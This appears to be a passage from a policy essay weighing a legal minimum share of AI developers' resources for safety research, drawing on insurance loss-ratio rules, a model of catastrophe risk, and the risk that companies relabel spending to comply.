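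The insurance record partly supports this argument. Insurers below the minimum raised their average ratio by about 7 percentage points. Relabeled overhead can explain only a small part of that increase, and most of it came from higher claims payments. It is less certain whether those payments bought anything worthwhile, and the same doubt would apply to a developer that had to expand its safety budget many times over in a single year.

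Gan's model illustrates how much the money could lower the risk of catastrophe if it did produce useful research. It assumes that a developer initially uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research, and that the risk is 75 percent if nothing changes. Raising the safety share to about 15 percent, with computing power taken from customers, lowers the risk to about 58 percent. Raising it to about 26 percent at first and returning to 5 percent later lowers the risk to 52 percent for the same loss to customers, because early discoveries protect against more of the later danger.

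Those figures depend on the model's assumptions, and the 75 percent starting point comes from an invented scenario. The model also assumes that computing power assigned to safety produces real knowledge, an assumption that relabeling and padding would undermine. The comparison of timing may be more useful than the risk figures, because it suggests that a fixed annual percentage is a crude target even when a developer complies honestly.

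A common definition would also produce comparable data. Investors can't calculate what Anthropic spends on safety, even from its detailed filing, and another company might define the term differently. Economists discovered inflated claims estimates largely because insurers had to report the same items every year. Standard reports on AI spending could make gaming easier to detect too. But this benefit comes mainly from disclosure, so a law could achieve much of it without requiring a minimum share.

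A legal minimum would give safety teams more leverage inside a company. A leader of OpenAI's safety team said it had struggled for computing power, and he could only appeal to the company's promise. Under a legal share, such a leader could show management what each dollar of shortfall would cost the company. The argument is plausible, but the insurance studies don't test it, and management might respond by relabeling other projects as the safety team's work.

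Some developers might welcome a rule that also applied to their rivals. Anthropic says it wants the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development, and thezvi reads its IPO filing to mean that it won't slow down alone. A minimum safety share for all developers would address the same fear of falling behind less cautious competitors, though wanting coordination on pace doesn't imply support for a safety share.

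AI Futures Project's low starting share may be the most sensible way to test the idea. At 5 percent, developers would have less to gain from gaming the rule, and regulators could learn which definitions and records worked before more money depended on them. But a developer already above 5 percent wouldn't have to add any safety research, so regulators would learn more about how to measure the share than about whether a larger one made AI safer.
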